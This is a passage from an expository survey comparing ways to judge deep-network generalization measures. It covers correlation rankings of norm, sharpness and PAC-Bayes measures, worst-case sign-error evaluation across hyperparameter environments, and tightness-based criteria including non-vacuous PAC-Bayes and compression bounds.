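| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.762 | Backwards for all seven settings |
| Distance from initialization | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 | −0.833 | Right about depth, backwards for the other six |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.270 | Right for all seven, but mostly through depth |
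| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.758 | −0.593 | Slightly better than chance |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.546 | −0.076 | Good on learning rate, weight decay and batch size |
| Sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.816 | −0.359 | Right for every setting except dropout |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.148 | Right for all seven, and the best overall |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.141 | 0.119 | Right for all seven, but modest |
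| Steps to reach a loss of 0.1 | −0.264 | −0.279 | 0.440 | −0.861 | Slower training went with smaller gaps |
| Oracle with 2 points of noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 | 0.657 | For comparison |

More dropout shrank the generalization gap in nearly every comparison, and ranking networks by dropout alone gives a $\psi$ of 0.969. More depth shrank it almost as consistently (0.909). Stronger weight decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches also helped, with scores between 0.65 and 0.74. Width barely mattered (0.171), and the choice of optimizer had no consistent effect.

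Magnitude-aware sharpness scores higher than the oracle on Ψ but much lower on τ. The oracle's noise matters less across the whole collection, where the generalization gaps differ more, but sharpness is still unreliable for comparing very different networks.

### VC dimension

The VC dimension rises with every added layer, but deeper networks had smaller generalization gaps. Its depth score was −0.909, the same score one would get by predicting a larger gap with each added layer. Width couldn't offset this, because wider networks also had slightly smaller gaps, and the measure doesn't depend on the other five settings. Counting the weights gave the same Ψ. Jiang and colleagues took these results as confirmation of the familiar observation that overparameterization improves generalization.

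A defender of the VC account could object that adding depth changed other things besides capacity. Each block in these networks halves the resolution of the image, and the network averages over the remaining positions at the end. A network with two blocks therefore bases its scores on patches of only 7 by 7 pixels, while one with four blocks uses patches that cover nearly the whole 32-by-32 image. This difference probably affects generalization.

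The objection is fair for depth. But widening a network adds capacity without changing the size of the patches, and the VC dimension was still slightly negatively correlated with the gap when width varied (−0.171). A defender can say at most that capacity had little influence on the gap in this range and that other factors outweighed it, which gives up most of the claim that capacity explains the gap.

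### Norms, distances and margins

The spectral bound did worst in the table, partly because it multiplies squared norms over the layers. The product grows with nearly every added layer, so when depth varies, the bound effectively measures the number of layers.

Jiang and colleagues tried to correct for this. In a ReLU network one can shift scale between layers without changing the function until all $d$ layers have the same norm. The sum of squared norms is then

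$$d\left(\prod_{i=1}^{d}\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^{1/d}.$$

Suppose one network has two layers, each with a squared norm of 100, and another has four layers, each with a squared norm of 20. The deeper network looks more complex when measured by the product of the squared norms (160,000 versus 10,000), but simpler when measured by the rebalanced sum (80 versus 200).

With the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights), this change moved the depth score from −0.909 to 0.913 and τ from −0.297 to 0.418. That is the second-highest τ of any measure in the study, above the sharpness bound, which weakens the claim that norms fail and sharpness succeeds. With the spectral norm, τ rose only from −0.559 to 0.102, and Ψ stayed negative because the scores for the other six settings were still negative.

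I would be a mistake to credit all of the Frobenius improvement to theory, though.

When the product is large, taking its $d$-th root shrinks it most in the deepest networks, almost regardless of the weights. The rebalanced spectral measure has a depth score of 0.909, the same score as counting layers in the right direction.

Defenders of norms can best reply by pointing to dropout. Dropout shrinks the gap, but networks trained with more of it had larger spectral norms, larger weights overall and longer distances from initialization. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dropout's randomness may be partly responsible for this growth. If so, a large norm may not mean the same thing in networks trained with dropout as in those trained without it, and one could limit the theory to the latter. Excluding dropout helps the rebalanced Frobenius norm, whose average over the other six settings is a respectable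 0.47.

Dropout alone doesn't explain the spectral bound's poor result, because the bound also scored −0.665 on the learning rate. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) trained their networks without dropout in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, and the spectral measures still did poorly on average. The path norm and some PAC-Bayes measures again did well on average. However, all 24 measures they tested failed completely in at least one comparison.

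Surprisingly, networks that had moved farther from their initialization tended to have smaller generalization gaps, although several theories suggest that networks which stay near their starting point generalize better. Jiang and colleagues still found a negative correlation when they looked only at networks trained without weight decay, which had seemed a possible cause because it pulls weights toward zero and so away from their starting values.

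Training time is another possible explanation. The correlations for distance and for the number of steps to reach a loss of 0.1 have the same sign for six of the seven settings, and both are strongly negative for dropout. A network that needs more steps has more opportunity to move, so distance may partly reflect how long training took. The study didn't separate the two, and a defender of the theory could reasonably ask for a comparison of networks trained for the same number of steps.

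The path norm is the only norm in the table that did well without modification. Its τ of 0.373 is barely above the 0.362 of the hypothetical measure that reflects only depth, but its Ψ is more impressive, averaging about 0.21 over the six settings other than depth. The result may be fragile, because Zhang and Louis (2025) report in *Position* that changing the learning rate or the variant of SGD can reverse the path norm's trend as the training set grows. The related Fisher–Rao norm, which uses the gradient of the loss and gives a lower bound on the path norm, had a τ of only 0.078 and tended to rank networks of different depths in the wrong order.

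Margins alone were little better than chance at predicting generalization, as margin theory implies for margins not corrected for scale. The stopping rule also limited how much they could vary, because every network was trained to the same average loss, 0.01. With a single rival class, that loss on one image corresponds to a margin of about 4.6, so typical margins were fairly similar across networks. The study also used only margins at the output, not the hidden-layer margins that had predicted generalization gaps well in 2018.

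(The study's appendix prints the inverse-margin row with every sign reversed. The signs in the table above fit better with the other results: dividing the norm products by the margin mostly shifts their scores in the direction these signs imply.)

### PAC-Bayes and sharpness

The PAC-Bayes and sharpness bounds in the table measure the distance of the weights from zero. Measuring from the initial weights instead lowers τ from 0.293 to 0.064 for PAC-Bayes and from 0.400 to 0.282 for sharpness. This is consistent with the poor results for distance from initialization, but it does not fit the theory well, since the initial weights are a natural center for the prior.

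The sharpness bound ranks networks better than the PAC-Bayes bound, even though it is always looser. Its scores also support what Keskar and colleagues reported about large batches. Among networks that differ only in batch size, it scored 0.542, well above the oracle's 0.380.

Both bounds combine the size of the weights with the amount of perturbation the network tolerates. When Jiang and colleagues removed the size of the weights, τ went from 0.293 to 0.303 for PAC-Bayes and from 0.400 to 0.399 for sharpness. So the size of the weights, which the theorems need, contributed almost nothing to the ranking.

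Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a defense in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, arguing that combining sharpness and complexity into one number with a fixed formula may have discarded information. They keep the two separate and predict that one network will have a smaller generalization gap than another only when it is lower on both. This prediction failed in 3.4% of cases for an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization, with the size of the weights as the complexity measure.

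That figure is not comparable with a τ over all pairs, because the method makes no prediction when one network is sharper and the other more complex. Predicting those pairs would require a theory of how sharpness and complexity trade off. More usefully, Cheng and colleagues found that the failure rate rose from 3.4% to 49.5% when they measured sharpness with vanishingly small perturbations instead of large ones. The 2019 measures all used fairly large perturbations, which were increased until the training error reached 10%, and this may be one reason they worked.

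### Scaling perturbations to the weights

Under the winning measure, $1/\alpha'^2$, each weight can change only in proportion to its own size. Jiang and colleagues explain that a perturbation of fixed size can flip the sign of many small weights, which ruins the network long before the large weights have changed much. If every weight changes by less than its own size, no sign can flip, so the test can use larger perturbations.

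Scaling each perturbation to the size of its weight also removes plain sharpness's sensitivity to rescaled layers. For example, two consecutive weights of 2 and 3 multiply a positive input by 6. If each weight can move by 0.5, the product can reach $2.5\times3.5=8.75$. Rescaling the weights to 0.2 and 30 leaves the function unchanged, but the product can now reach $0.7\times30.5=21.35$. If each weight can move by 10% instead, the product can reach 7.26 in both cases.

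For worst-case sharpness, the scaling raised τ from 0.399 to 0.484 and Ψ from 0.406 to 0.516. For the version that averages over random noise, it raised τ from 0.303 to 0.365 but lowered Ψ from 0.346 to 0.315. Ignoring irrelevant rescaling therefore does not guarantee a better ranking. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure that ignores such rescaling, and it also treats this property as necessary but not sufficient.

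The success of $1/\alpha'^2$ is also not quite a success for a PAC-Bayes theorem. Jiang and colleagues did derive a bound for perturbations that scale with the weights. For a network with $p$ weights, its main term is

$$\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{p}\ln\frac{\epsilon^2+\bigl(\alpha'^2+4\ln(2p/\delta)\bigr)\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2/p}{\epsilon^2+\alpha'^2\,|w_i-w_{0,i}|^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, 0.001. The sum has one term per weight, and $\alpha'$ appears only inside the logarithms. Doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the sum, while even a large change in $\alpha'$ makes a modest difference to each term.

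As a result, the bound behaves much like a count of weights when the architecture changes. Its depth and width scores are −0.909 and −0.171, the same as those of the VC dimension, and its τ is −0.225, or −0.158 with zero as the starting point. The excellent ranking comes from using $\alpha'$ alone, without the rest of the bound. PAC-Bayes theory did point to the right quantity, but Keskar and colleagues had already proposed a very similar one without a theorem.

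### Training speed and gradient noise

Some measures describe the course of training rather than the size or sharpness of the final network. One idea from earlier theory is that networks that train faster generalize better because they have less opportunity to adapt to individual examples. But adaptive optimizers such as Adam often speed up training and produce networks that generalize worse.

Jiang and colleagues counted the steps each network needed to reduce its loss to 0.1, and then from 0.1 to 0.01. Networks that were slower in the early phase tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what the simple theory suggests. The number of steps in the later phase was nearly uninformative, with a τ of −0.088. Dropout again complicates the result, since it slows training and shrinks the gap. The early step count had its most negative score, −0.861, among networks that differed only in dropout.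 A defender of the speed theory could therefore say that the comparison mixes up fast learning with the absence of a useful regularizer.

Gradient noise did better. It is how much the gradient, the direction in which training would change the weights, varies from one example to another. Its τ was only 0.070 after a single pass through the data, but 0.311 at the end of training, when it was positive for all seven settings. Jiang and colleagues interpreted low final noise as a kind of flatness, and believed they were the first to observe the connection between gradient noise and generalization.

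The figure for final gradient noise is less reliable than the others in the table. Over five repetitions of the experiment, the measure's average τ was 0.252, and its score on dropout fell to nearly zero. The scores of most other measures hardly changed between repetitions.

### Credit for ranking networks backwards

The conditional mutual information score ranks the norm measures differently from τ. The spectral bound has the worst τ in the table but the highest score among the main norm measures, at 0.036, compared with 0.024 for the path norm and 0.013 for distance from initialization.

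This happens because the score ignores direction. A τ of −0.537 means that the spectral bound orders only 23% of pairs correctly, so reversing its ranking would get 77% right. Either way, the ranking removes about 0.22 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about which network has the larger gap, which agrees with the 0.219 that Jiang and colleagues report before holding any setting fixed. The path norm orders most pairs correctly without being reversed, but fewer than 77%, so it scores only 0.103.

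Much of the spectral bound's information is about depth. Its score drops from 0.219 to 0.081 once depth is known, and its final score, the lowest with two settings fixed, is 0.036. This is still higher than the path norm's final score, so the bound carries some information beyond the number of layers.

Jiang and colleagues write that magnitude-aware sharpness has the highest mutual information overall. This measure, the best in the study, scores 0.054, which is the highest value in their main tables. But their appendix gives 0.056 for the spectral bound measured from the initial weights. That bound has a τ of −0.576, which means it ranks more than three quarters of pairs backwards.

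### How far the results carry

Jiang and colleagues concluded that their experiments confirmed the effectiveness of PAC-Bayes bounds and made them a promising direction for explaining generalization. They also recommended more work on optimization-based measures and called the failures of the norm-based measures surprising. The evidence for sharpness is good, but the conclusion about PAC-Bayes bounds is too generous. The original PAC-Bayes bound had a lower τ than the path norm, and the best measure was only one part of a bound that ranked networks backwards when used in full.

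They acknowledged that the experiment covered only seven settings, fairly small convolutional networks and two image datasets, so it did not show how sharpness would fare in larger and newer networks. Within those limits, the main pattern held up on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Magnitude-aware sharpness had a τ of 0.568 and a Ψ of 0.517 there, and the spectral bound's correlation was again strongly negative.

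The ranking of the best measures depended on when training stopped. In another run on CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues stopped at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01. Magnitude-aware sharpness fell to a τ of 0.361 and a Ψ of 0.256, and the path norm overtook it with 0.389 and 0.345. One possible reason is that networks stopped this early still misclassify some training examples, so they start at different distances from the 10% error that defines $\alpha'$. The sharpness measure then partly reflects how well each network has fitted its training data.

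## The view that a theory is only as good as its worst prediction

In the 2019 results, the sharpness bound had a respectable Ψ of 0.398, although it mostly got the effect of dropout backwards. Ψ is an average, so the bound's successes on the other six settings offset that failure. Dziugaite and colleagues agree that researchers should judge theories of generalization by their predictions about many trained networks, but they reject averaging. They think a theory should give reasonable predictions across the whole range of settings under study. By that standard, the sharpness bound's success with batch size doesn't make up for its failure with dropout.

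This complaint applies more to Ψ than to the full 2019 tables, which listed each setting separately and so showed the dropout failure. But those separate scores are also averages. The −0.359 for dropout is taken over 729 groups of networks with different depths, widths and so on, so it doesn't show whether sharpness failed moderately in all the groups or completely in some.

Dziugaite and colleagues count any systematic rule for predicting generalization as a theory, and they describe two extremes. One is VC theory, which uses only the architecture and the number of training examples, so it applies to every dataset and training method. But its predictions are poor, because its bounds are vacuous and it gets the effects of width and depth wrong. The other extreme is to estimate generalization from the error on a test set. This estimate is accurate for any network, but it depends on every detail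 of the weights and the data, and it doesn't explain why the network does well.

A satisfying theory must use some facts about the data or the training method, but it should give up some precision to depend on fewer irrelevant details. If two measures predict equally well, Dziugaite and colleagues may prefer the one that needs less information. They also expect useful theories to have a limited scope, and give the example of bounds for support vector machines, which explain good performance in some situations and not in others. So a theory should hold throughout a range of experimental changes that researchers choose carefully, but it need not hold under every conceivable change.

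### Environments and sign-errors

The framework comes from distributional robustness, an approach in statistics that judges a predictor by its error in the worst of several data sources. Here the sources are *environments*. An environment $e$ is a pair of training settings that differ in one hyperparameter, such as a depth of 2 against a depth of 3 with everything else equal. Train a network $a$ with the first settings and a network $b$ with the second, each from a random start. The *sign-error* of a measure $\mu$ is then

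$$\mathrm{SE}(e)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\bigl[\,1-\operatorname{sign}(g_a-g_b)\,\operatorname{sign}(\mu_a-\mu_b)\,\bigr],$$

where $g$ is the generalization gap and the expectation runs over the random starts. This is the probability that the measure orders the two networks wrongly, with a tie counting as half an error. A coin flip would score 0.5. The *robust sign-error* is the sign-error in the worst environment of the chosen family $\mathcal F$:

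$$\max_{e\in\mathcal F}\ \mathrm{SE}(e).$$

Averaging the sign-error instead of taking its maximum gives a measure very close to Ψ on a different scale, since a Ψ score corresponds to an average sign-error of $(1-\Psi)/2$. For example, magnitude-aware sharpness has a Ψ of 0.516, which corresponds to an average sign-error of about 0.24.

In the four-network example, the measure has a sign-error of 0 in the two environments where depth changes and 1 in the two where the learning rate changes. Its average sign-error is therefore 0.5 and its robust sign-error is 1.

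For the real test, Dziugaite and colleagues trained convolutional networks of the same general type as in 2019. They used five learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01, five depths from two to six blocks, five widths from 200 to 400 filters, four training-set sizes from 6,250 to 50,000 images, and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They trained each of the 1,000 combinations ten times. As in 2019, they stopped training at a loss of 0.01, but they computed the loss on the whole training set instead of estimating it from random batches. They excluded about 300 of the 10,000 runs because those runs didn't reach the target loss.

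Each environment has ten networks on either side and so 100 pairs to rank. Over all the environments this comes to about 1.6 million pairs. (The count seems to include each pair of settings in both orders. Five widths form only ten pairs, which at 200 combinations of the other settings gives 2,000 environments, and the study counts 4,000. The duplication doesn't affect any sign-error.)

### Filtering out sampling noise

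A worst-case score is easy to spoil with noise. If two networks have nearly the same true gap, the one with the larger measured gap may simply have had bad luck with the test images, and a measure that ranks them correctly will appear to be wrong. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore give each pair a weight that depends on how far apart the measured gaps are. With $m$ test images and a measured difference of $\Delta$, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies that the true gaps have the same order as the measured ones with probability at least

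$$\chi=\left(1-2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}\right)^2 .$$

The weight of a pair is $\chi-0.5$, or zero if that is negative. With 10,000 test images, $\chi$ is 0.53 for a difference of 2 points and 0.96 for a difference of 3 points. Any pair that differs by less than about 2 points therefore has zero weight.

Some environments then have too few usable pairs. The study measures how many remain with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If all 100 pairs have equal weight, this is 100, and if only ten pairs have any weight, it is at most 10. The study discards environments with an effective sample size below 12, which leaves 328 of the 4,000 environments in which only the width changed.

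The filter is very strict because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst possible distribution of errors. At an error rate of 15%, the difference between two networks measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of only about half a point, so a measured difference of 2 points is almost certainly real. Yet the inequality guarantees the order of the two networks with a probability of only about one half. Many of the smaller differences that the filter removes must also be real. The results for width therefore describe the 8% of environments where width made an unusually large difference.

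The main finding doesn't depend on these choices. When Dziugaite and colleagues turned off the noise weighting, the average sign-error of many measures rose, as one would expect if noise makes some orderings unpredictable, but the maximum stayed the same.

### Every measure failed completely somewhere

The study tested 24 measures, most of them adapted from the 2019 measures. All 24 had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that each measure ordered all the usable pairs wrongly in at least one environment. Some measures still had low sign-errors in a large majority of environments, so the study then examined each hyperparameter separately.

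The effect of training-set size was the easiest to predict. More training data generally shrinks the gap, and most measures predicted this, partly because the study divided each measure's complexity term by the number of training images before taking the square root. A measure whose complexity term stays constant therefore falls automatically as the training set grows. But in some measures the complexity term, a product of Frobenius norms, grew so quickly with more data that the measure rose while the gap fell, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had recently found the same problem in an analysis designed to look for it. The environment search found it automatically, while the low average sign-errors of these measures would have hidden it.

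Dividing by the training-set size may also explain an odd result in the draft that Dziugaite and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS. One reviewer noted that the count of weights had the best average score of all the measures. The count is almost never wrong when only the training-set size changes, and it always ties when only the learning rate changes, which counts as half an error. Few theorists would accept the count as the best explanation of generalization, so this result is a good argument against relying on the average.

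The effect of depth was much harder to predict. Every measure again had a robust sign-error of 1, and many failed in most of the depth environments. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better. The noise-averaged version of magnitude-aware sharpness usually predicted the effect of going from three blocks to four, but it failed completely between four and five. Almost all of its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

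For changes in width, every measure had a robust sign-error close to 1. Dziugaite and colleagues say that few environments were usable because all the networks were so overparameterized that adding width changed the generalization gap very little. One reviewer asked why they hadn't tried a broader range of widths, which would have better tested whether the measures or the experiment were at fault.

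Norm-based measures predicted generalization better than the others when the learning rate changed. In a 2019 study, sharpness did best in this setting and the spectral bound ranked learning rates backwards, but the two studies trained different populations of networks.

### Predicting the size of the gap

An appendix drops the pairs and tries to predict the gap of a single network in percentage points. An environment is now one combination of settings with its ten runs, which gives 1,000 environments. For each measure, Dziugaite and colleagues choose one slope $a$ and one constant $b$ for all the environments, so as to make the worst average squared error as small as possible:

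$$\min_{a\ge 0,\;b}\ \max_{e}\ \mathbb E\bigl[(a\mu+b-g)^2\bigr].$$

The slope can't be negative, because a larger value of the measure is supposed to mean a larger gap. The baseline ignores the measure and fits only the constant. If there were just two environments, with gaps of 10 and 20 points, it would predict 15 for both and be off by 5.

Many measures beat this baseline, with flatness-based PAC-Bayes measures and the path norm among the best. This is encouraging because these measures also did relatively well at ranking. But only the size of the improvement is informative, because a measure can't do worse than the baseline here. The fit uses the true gaps of the same networks on which it is scored, and setting the slope to zero gives the baseline.

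The measures had very similar average errors, but their worst errors differed more. Dziugaite and colleagues take this as further evidence that averages hide failures. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because they chose the slope and constant to minimize the worst error rather than the average error. A fairer comparison would fit the slope and constant separately for each criterion.

They also repeated the regression with broader environments. In one version, each environment held all the runs that differed in only one hyperparameter (1,350 environments). In another, each held all the runs that shared one hyperparameter value, such as a depth of 2 (21 environments). The difference between worst and average errors shrank, but the order of the measures stayed much the same. So in the regression, at least, the leading measures are the same however the networks are grouped, which is less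 clearly true of the ranking test.

### Is the worst case too harsh?

The reviewers of the paper by Dziugaite and colleagues disagreed about the criterion. One compared the method to experimental physics and thought that papers proposing bounds should probably adopt it once suitable benchmarks existed. Another asked why the worst case is a better quantity than the average, and after reading the reply still found using the worst case "only poetically justified" by the remark about a theory's weakest link.

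A better justification comes from the causal literature that the study draws on. If a measure captures everything that determines the gap, its predictions hold whichever setting changes, so one clear failure shows that it misses something. This argument is sound, but a failure only rules out the measure as a complete explanation. If the gap has several causes, a measure that captures one of them will still fail wherever another cause changes more. Margins, for example, could matter a great deal and still rank networks in the wrong order when extra layers also let the network use larger patches of the image. The worst-case score treats such a measure like one that has nothing to do with generalization. Dziugaite and colleagues do not claim to identify causes, and they say that a useful theory may rely on correlations that hold only within a certain range.

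Taking the maximum error over thousands of environments also gives almost any imperfect measure a bad score. If environments were independent, a measure with a 0.1% chance of failing completely in each one would have a 63% chance of at least one complete failure among 1,000. The exact figure means little, because environments are not independent and each contains only 20 networks. In this study, all 24 measures received the same maximum error, so it can't be used to choose among them.

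How finely one divides the environments also matters, as a third reviewer pointed out. An experiment in the study's appendix confirms this by merging all the environments with the same change, such as depth 2 to depth 3, and averaging over the other settings. The robust sign-error of some measures, including the noise-averaged magnitude-aware sharpness and the path norm divided by the margin, then fell well below 1. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that the merged version is too easy because it averages failures away. One could equally conclude that these two measures capture the usual effect of each change and fail only in particular combinations of settings. Both readings are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the theory claims to cover those combinations.

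They answer the charge of harshness mainly by reporting each measure's average sign-error and 90th percentile as well as its maximum. The 90th percentile is the sign-error that the measure stays below in 90% of environments. On SVHN alone, every measure still had a maximum of 1, but many had 90th percentiles much closer to zero, and the path norm made no errors when depth changed.

They could also locate the failures. For the PAC-Bayes bound measured from zero, only ten SVHN depth environments had a sign-error above 0.01, and all ten involved very wide networks trained at low learning rates on just 6,250 images. The 16 failures on width all involved networks with two blocks, trained at fairly high learning rates on fewer than 50,000 images. A theorist can use these details, which a Ψ of 0.36 does not provide, to check, for example, which step of the argument fails for wide networks with little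 data.

Narrowing a theory's range after it fails is risky, however, because any measure looks robust once one removes the environments where it failed. If a theorist restricts the PAC-Bayes bound to networks with enough data, the new claim needs a test on networks that were not used to choose the restriction.

In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) offer a more principled defense of percentiles for a related problem, training classifiers to work in new surroundings, such as on wildlife cameras at new sites. They argue that classifiers trained for the average site lack robustness, while those trained for the worst site tend to be too conservative. They instead minimize a chosen percentile of the error across sites. If new sites come from the same distribution as the old ones, the error at a new site has a 90% chance of falling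 below the 90th percentile.

This reasoning only partly applies to sign-errors. Camera sites might plausibly be a sample of all the places where someone could put a camera, but a grid of hyperparameters isn't a sample of anything. The number of depth environments depends on how many depths the researchers tried, so "90% of environments" means 90% of that grid. Eastwood and colleagues also want a classifier that usually works, whereas a theorist may learn most from the remaining 10% of environments.

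### Whether the 2019 test was already a worst case

The reviewer who compared the method to physics also thought that the 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues had done something very similar. That study's conditional mutual information score takes the lowest result over all the choices of settings to hold fixed. Dziugaite and colleagues reply that the minimum is taken only over which settings to fix, and that the score still averages over their values. For example, if a measure failed only in networks with two blocks, the score with depth fixed would average that failure with the results for four and eight blocks. They add that the 2019 study fixed at most two settings at a time, so a third could still affect both the measure and the gap.

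The reply is right about the averaging. The reviewer was not fully persuaded and suggested that the new test lies between the 2019 score and a stricter version that fixes every setting. That is a reasonable description, except that a consistently reversed ranking earns credit under the mutual information score but not under the sign-error.

The 2020 competition used a compromise of this kind. Jiang and colleagues describe how its official score took the minimum for each collection of networks and then averaged over the collections. An entry could therefore do badly on one dataset and make up for it on another.

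### What later studies kept

Later researchers have often continued to use averages. *Intraclass clustering* (2021) uses Ψ, chosen "for its simplicity and intuitiveness", and *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023) also averages over settings. In *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis*, Vakanski and Xian (2021) tested 25 measures on networks that classify breast ultrasound images, varying only the networks' depth. They adopted the noise weights, but their description of the "robust" coefficient contains no maximum over environments. They moved the results for that coefficient to an appendix for lack of space.

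The 2026 study by Nakai and colleagues follows the original most closely and shares one author with it, Ioannis Mitliagkas. It applies the same environments, sign-errors and noise weights to networks tested on corrupted images, and reports the mean, the 90th percentile and the maximum. For one architecture, many measures did no better than chance on average when the learning rate changed, but much better when weight decay changed. A good average score therefore did not show whether a measure would help someone tuning the learning rate.

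Nakai and colleagues also scored measures by the size of their mistakes, which the sign-error ignores beyond its noise filter. They used each measure to pick one network from a set, then computed how much larger its gap was than the smallest in the set, as a share of the range of gaps in the set. Over 26 sets, a magnitude-aware sharpness measure averaged 0.13, compared with 0.39 for a random pick. If the gaps in a set ran from 10 to 20 points, 0.13 would mean a network with a gap of 11.3. The sets included only networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less, a cutoff the researchers hadn't fixed in advance. Even so, the result shows that a measure can misorder many pairs and still be quite good at finding a network with a small gap.

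Zhang and Louis cite both large studies as evidence that no single measure explains generalization under every change, but they object that such comparisons often check only whether the measure and the generalization gap move in the same direction. If adding a block to a network lowers the gap by one point and the measure by a factor of a million, the average and worst-case sign-errors are both zero.

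## The view that a bound should be judged by how tight it is

On this view, a theory should be judged by how close its bound comes to the true error, and a vacuous bound is a failure however well it ranks networks. A generalization bound is a guarantee about the size of an error, and a ranking score doesn't test that guarantee. Someone who has trained a network and wants to know whether it will misclassify 5% or 50% of new images can't find out from a measure that ranks 2,187 other networks well, but could from a bound of 6%.

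Dziugaite and Roy (2017) also make a logical argument for this view in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. If a theory holds that SGD generalizes because it finds weights with small norms, they argue, the explanation is incomplete without a bound that is non-vacuous for the networks in question. Without such a bound, the small norm has not been shown to explain the low error. They computed leading norm-based bounds for SGD-trained networks and found them vacuous. They expected this to surprise theorists, most of whom would have assumed that the bounds were only somewhat loose.

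Tightness can't be the only requirement, because an ordinary test set would then give the best bound without explaining anything. The view therefore concerns bounds computed from the training data alone. Nagarajan thinks tightness is critical for predicting a network's error in a high-stakes application. For an explanation, he would accept a ridiculously large bound if it rose and fell with the generalization gap.

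### The first non-vacuous bounds for large networks

Dziugaite and Roy started from the hypothesis that SGD finds good weights only where a large surrounding region of weights is nearly as good. If so, one can add a lot of noise to the weights without making them much worse, as a PAC-Bayes bound requires.

The usual calculation adds equally strong noise to every weight, which few networks tolerate. Dziugaite and Roy gave each weight its own noise variance $s_i$. With a prior of variance $\lambda$ around the random starting weights $w_0$, the divergence is

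$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)=\frac12\sum_i\left[\frac{s_i}{\lambda}-1-\ln\frac{s_i}{\lambda}+\frac{(w_i-w_{0,i})^2}{\lambda}\right].$$

A weight that hasn't moved and tolerates noise with the prior's full variance adds nothing to this sum. If the same weight tolerates only a hundredth of that variance, it adds 1.8 nats. So a network can have a million weights and still get a good bound, as long as few of them need precise values.

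The experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 55,000 training images and only two classes (0 to 4 and 5 to 9).

1. Train a network with SGD until it makes almost no training mistakes.
2. Run 200,000 further steps of gradient descent on the bound itself, adjusting the weights, the noise variances and $\lambda$. A smooth loss stands in for the training error.
3. Round $\lambda$ to a value on a grid fixed in advance. The theorem covers every value on the grid at once, for a small extra penalty, so it is legitimate to choose $\lambda$ after seeing the data.
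4. Draw 150,000 noisy networks, estimate their average training error $q$, and compute the final bound.

For the final bound they used a sharper version of the PAC-Bayes theorem than the one with the square root. It limits the error $p$ of the noisy network through

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

Their network with 600 hidden units had a divergence of 5,144 nats, or about 0.01 per weight, and its noisy version misclassified 2.8% of the training images. The square-root formula would give a bound of about 24.5%, while the sharper version gives 16.1%.

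| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error after SGD | Test error with noise | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| One of 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| Two of 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| Two of 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| Three of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
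| One of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | Vacuous |

The bounds are roughly five to six times the true error of the noisy networks, but they are real guarantees for networks with far more weights than training images. The best known upper limits on the VC dimension of these networks range from 26 million to 187 million, so a VC bound would be too loose to be useful. The PAC-Bayes bound becomes vacuous for random labels, as it should. However, the guarantee covers only the noisy networks, which make about twice as many mistakes as the ones SGD produced.

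These bounds would do badly in a ranking test. The six networks trained on true labels form 15 pairs. When the networks are ranked by their generalization gap after SGD, the bounds order ten pairs wrongly and three correctly, and the other two pairs have equal gaps. This isn't strong evidence against the theory, because the gaps differ by at most 0.4 points and some of that is sampling noise. But it shows that a tight bound need not rank networks well, even though a vacuous one can.

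### Compressing the network

A second way to get a non-vacuous bound is to compress the network into a small file. There are only $2^C$ possible files of $C$ bits, so the class of networks is finite, and the simple bound for finite classes applies. With a small extra term because nobody fixed the length of the file in advance, it reads

$$L\;\le\;\hat L+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

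With 50,000 images, a file of one kilobyte (8,000 bits) adds about 24 percentage points to the training error. Storing the small Inception network from the random-label experiment at the usual 32 bits for each of its 1.65 million weights would add about 1,900 points, so the bound is informative only if the network can be compressed far below that size.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied standard compression tools to trained networks and got the first non-vacuous bounds on ImageNet, but described them as "far from tight". The paper estimated that a sharp bound would require compressing the network to about 30 kilobytes, roughly a tenth of the size it had achieved.

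Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, got much closer by changing how the network trains. Instead of adjusting all $D$ weights freely, they adjust a short list of $d$ numbers $w$ and compute the weights as

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw,$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the random starting weights and $P$ is a fixed random matrix. A random seed is enough to regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$, so the file only has to store $w$. They then round the entries of $w$ to a few learned values and give the common values shorter codes. Their best file for MNIST took 0.38 kilobytes, and the one for ImageNet took 46.3, down from 358 in earlier work.

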